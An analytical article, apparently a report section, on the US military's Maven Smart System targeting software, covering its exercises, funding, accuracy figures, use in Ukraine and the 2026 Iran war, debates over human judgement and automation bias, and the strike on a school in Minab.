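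Drones again came first in the preparations for 26-3. According to Hocson (2026), *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*, more than 50 companies met at Fort Bragg from 11 to 13 August 2026, and soldiers flew drones nearby to learn what each company's sensor could detect, track and identify. Staff Sgt. Jacob Schmall, who worked on the evaluation, said the corps was not looking for "one system that does everything" because no single sensor could deal with every kind of drone. In the U.S. Army's *Learning Lessons from Ukraine*, Lt. Gen. Greg Anderson, the corps' commander, described the larger aim as layered defence for divisions and corps. Hocson does not rank the sensors or give detection rates. The Army scheduled 26-3 for September but does not appear to have published any results.

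Plans to take the series to Japan may have changed. St Clair wrote in December 2025 that Scarlet Dragon would shift to Yama Sakura, an annual exercise with Japan's army, in 2026. Yama Sakura opened on 2 September with about 700 Americans, 5,200 Japanese and 280 Australians. *Yama Sakura 91 begins trilateral command post exercise* (Downs and Sagucio, 2026) names four US organisations that took part, none of them the XVIII Airborne Corps. Adnkronos' *Japan, U.S., Australia to Start Drill on Invasion Scenario* (2026) reports that the US Army planned to use AI there. It also describes Maven Smart System, which the corps helped develop, but does not clearly say that the exercise would use it. Yama Sakura may have used Maven without the corps taking part.

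### A permanent place in the budget

By then, the software no longer depended on the corps to spread it. Besides the combatant commands, CSIS lists the Joint Staff, intelligence agencies and NATO allies among its users. The software reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number had doubled every six months for over two years, and CSIS relied on that claim to estimate about 80,000 users in 2026. Both figures could include people who have an account but seldom use it.

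Allies need a version of Maven Smart System that hides some of the data. The software can restrict what users see by role and security clearance, which Probasco says helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The software also has a portal for requests to release intelligence to foreign partners. It includes a policy library that uses a language model, which may speed up the notoriously slow release process.

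For years Maven Smart System relied mostly on temporary, experimental funding. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its computer-vision models while the CDAO paid for its licences. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the system would become a program of record, an approved purchasing programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He gave the CDAO 30 days to assume oversight of it. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the system and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

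Feinberg justified the change by saying the software was important to the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that plan and had "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". More money will not fix that unless commands share what went wrong in their exercises as well as the software they produced.

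The new status should give suppliers steadier income, which matters to small companies that could not afford to work without a contract. But the contractors Probasco interviewed had liked the flexible contracts and avoiding the usual programme-office procedures. If those procedures now apply, the corps may find it harder to try a new supplier for a single 90-day cycle.

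## Accuracy, use in war and the dispute over human judgement

The corps has said much more about the speed of Maven Smart System than about its accuracy. The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in February 2024. In tests, the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps' analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting. The algorithms were trained mostly on images of deserts and did worse elsewhere. Their accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times, which attributes the numbers to Pentagon data.

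### What 60 per cent might mean

"Correctly identified" could describe two different results. If the algorithms missed 40 of every 100 tanks, the staff would lose targets. If 40 of every 100 boxes the algorithms drew were around something other than a tank, analysts would have to catch the mistakes before someone fired. Neither article states which result the testers measured, how many objects they used, or whether the analysts had the same images as the algorithms and no time limit. The comparison also does not measure speed, which was the corps' main reason for using algorithms.

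The system's accuracy in practice depends on the analyst who checks the boxes. Suppose 60 per cent of boxes are right, and an analyst judges 84 per cent of them correctly whatever the algorithm suggests. Out of 1,000 boxes, the analyst would accept 504 that were right and 64 that were wrong. About one accepted target in nine would be a mistake, compared with four in ten if the analyst accepted everything. Real analysts probably fall between the two because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

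The models' accuracy has always depended on their surroundings. More than half of the detections in Maven's early use in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so the developers could not easily adapt the models to each new landscape.

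The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. Computer vision has improved since 2024 and the corps kept reworking its algorithms, so the old figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. The algorithms' sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions is more likely to have lasted, since no army can collect images of every place and season in advance.

Soldiers in the exercises noticed that the algorithms became less accurate when the weather changed. Probasco regards operators' decisions to switch off failing algorithms as arguably "justified skepticism". The operators felt free to do this, which is a good sign, but they have to see enough mistakes to notice a drop in accuracy, and an operator who looks at each image for a few seconds may not notice one.

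### Snow, tanks and points of interest

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the corps's first large test outside the exercises. The corps sent people to help US European Command set up a targeting cell. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for better algorithms. The companies retrained models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Tanks that had lost their turrets caused further trouble, and the cloud-computing bill reached $1 million a month, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

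By May the corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", packages that often included an object's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The name let American officials avoid calling them targets, which might have implied that the United States was fighting Russia. According to Kraus, the corps shared 70 on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on the busiest day. The corps later set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

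The record counts only the points the Americans shared. The Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire, and the record doesn't include what they hit. No one has published how many of the points were wrong, or how many an algorithm found before a person did. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that the corps could repair its models quickly in a war and that an ally wanted the results, but weaker evidence of accuracy.

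By early 2024 the software had also helped US forces locate rocket launchers in Yemen, vessels in the Red Sea and possible targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. "Helped" could mean that an algorithm spotted a launcher nobody knew about, or that an analyst used the map to look up one that another source had reported.

### A thousand targets in a day

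The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached about 6,000 within ten days. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Adm. Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The command also said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. As of April, CENTCOM had not named Maven Smart System, but Manson told Hendrix that her reporting identified it as the system in use, with both computer vision and Anthropic's Claude.

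Manson stops short of saying that AI made the thousand strikes possible, telling Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that CENTCOM keeps a list of fixed targets, which the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers review. Many of the first day's targets presumably came from this list, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti. The campaign averaged about 600 targets a day for ten days and then about 250 a day for the next four weeks, which is consistent with the prepared targets running out, though a shortage of munitions or aircraft could have had the same effect. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted.

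According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure the system's capacity to process candidate targets, and CENTCOM has reported nothing close to 5,000 strikes in a day. A larger pool could let commanders be more selective, but it also gives staff five times as many candidates to check.

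The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", a criticism that applies even if every identification was correct.

### Forty-five seconds, or 3.6

An officer told Bloomberg for its 2024 feature that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cut the average time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. He had probably spent part of the two minutes opening other programs or copying coordinates, so he did not necessarily think less about each target with Maven. But an officer, apparently the same one, described his answers to the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he had little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. If he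 couldn't see the reasons, he could have used more time only to examine the image more closely.

The corps' goal is to make 1,000 decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives a figure of 3.6 seconds per decision, which is the time one person would have if they made them all. If a 20-person cell divided the work, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco calls the goal a vision, Army Times wrote only that the system "may" allow it, and no published result from Scarlet Dragon 26-1 or any other exercise shows the corps reaching it.

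The thousand decisions also include rejections. Probasco defines them as "choosing and dismissing targets", and an analyst can very quickly dismiss a barn that the software has labelled a tank. Suppose the cell rejects 900 candidates in 30 seconds each. Its 20 people would then have a combined seven and a half minutes of working time for each of the remaining 100, which might be enough to compare older images or look for civilians nearby. If the cell accepted most candidates, it would have far less time for each one.

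Adding staff helps the commander less. If one person has to approve those 100 targets within the hour, each gets 36 seconds. The commander must rely on what the staff and the software have prepared, so the quality of the approval depends on the earlier checks. The corps could answer much of the criticism by publishing the share of candidate targets its analysts reject and how long they spend on those they accept.

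### What the Pentagon requires

Pentagon policy is looser than military leaders' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a minimum review time or the number of reviewers. Manson told Hendrix that the wording implied something more like supervision. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons, the negotiations came down partly to what "appropriate" meant, Manson told Bateman.

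It is less clear whether the directive covers software like Maven Smart System. The 2023 version applies to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous category can include functions that point out potential targets and rank them. Maven Smart System does both, but it is separate software that sends data to many weapons, and the directive has no category for decision-support tools. Probasco lists the directive first among the policies that guide military AI but does not say that it governs Maven. According to Kraus, Donahue, the former corps commander, readily agreed that Maven was a weapons system, but he was not giving a legal ruling.

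The answer might change little. Since people still select the targets, Maven would probably count as part of a semi-autonomous system, and the directive requires special senior review only for certain autonomous weapons. The law of war applies either way, including the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target. So the directive offers little help in deciding how closely a person must examine a target before approving it, which is the main question Maven raises.

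### Where the saved time goes

The military answers its critics by saying that commanders always make the final decision. Manson accepts that they do, but her reporting from 2023 and 2024 shows the human role shrinking at earlier stages of the process. The system's developers had counted six points where a human took part in the decision. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one of these a human was becoming a supervisor.

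Supporters' argument that analysts work better with the algorithm than without it is stronger than their argument that a person makes the final click. It can be true even if the algorithm is no better than an analyst. Staff who no longer spend hours collecting images can use the time to examine them. With live shared data, an officer in another headquarters can spot a mistake that the first analyst missed. People also told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace what each person saw before a strike.

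There is some evidence that AI can detect things people miss. During a live raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Better detection could also protect civilians. A US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and a member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if AI had reached drone feeds sooner, though he can't know that. Another member told Manson that "The machine can't be worse than a human", but the 2024 test figures contradict this, at least for recognising objects.

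Some supporters think the United States will have no choice. "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this", Donahue told Manson. He also expected that "all this stuff will become automated", which is hard to reconcile with official assurances about human control. *90 Second War*, an article on the Australian Army professional site The Cove, describes the human in the loop at this tempo as a bottleneck who can supervise but can no longer originate every decision.

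Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target and that mistakes will follow. He said one design flaw can have outsized effects because the software combines so much of that intelligence. A faulty model can repeat the same error wherever it runs, so it can cause more mistakes than a tired analyst who misreads a few images.

The number of mistaken strikes also depends on how many strikes commanders order. If AI halved the rate of mistakes but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to strike more often, including in places where civilians are at risk. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether commanders will use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. The corps has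 promoted the system mainly with numbers about speed and output, which gives critics some reason to expect more attacks.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that went unchallenged, and AI that copied existing military tasks could speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

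### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in a letter from American lawmakers published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

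In March a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US responsibility, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The UN mission also attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. US responsibility for the strike is much better established than AI's role in it.

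Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list. The school stood on what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Iranian business listings also included the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since software can compare old and new images or search public records. It might have done so if someone had requested such a review, but his sources did not know whether anyone had.

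Bloomberg later reported a larger role for the software, according to EconoTimes. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven Smart System recommended it as a target. They also said some CENTCOM staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

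The two accounts are compatible. People may have left an outdated label in the records, the software may have turned it into a recommendation, and other people may then have trusted the recommendation because it came from the software. This would be automation bias without any failure of computer vision. It would also expose a weakness in the argument for shared data, because everyone using the map would have seen the same wrong label. Maven's map outlines schools and other no-strike sites in blue, but a school recorded as a military facility would presumably have no blue outline.

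This explanation still rests on anonymous sources. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and CENTCOM then held on to it, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings, O'Connor reported. A full account would need to establish who last checked the label, whether anyone compared it with a recent image, and how long the reviewers had before they approved the target.
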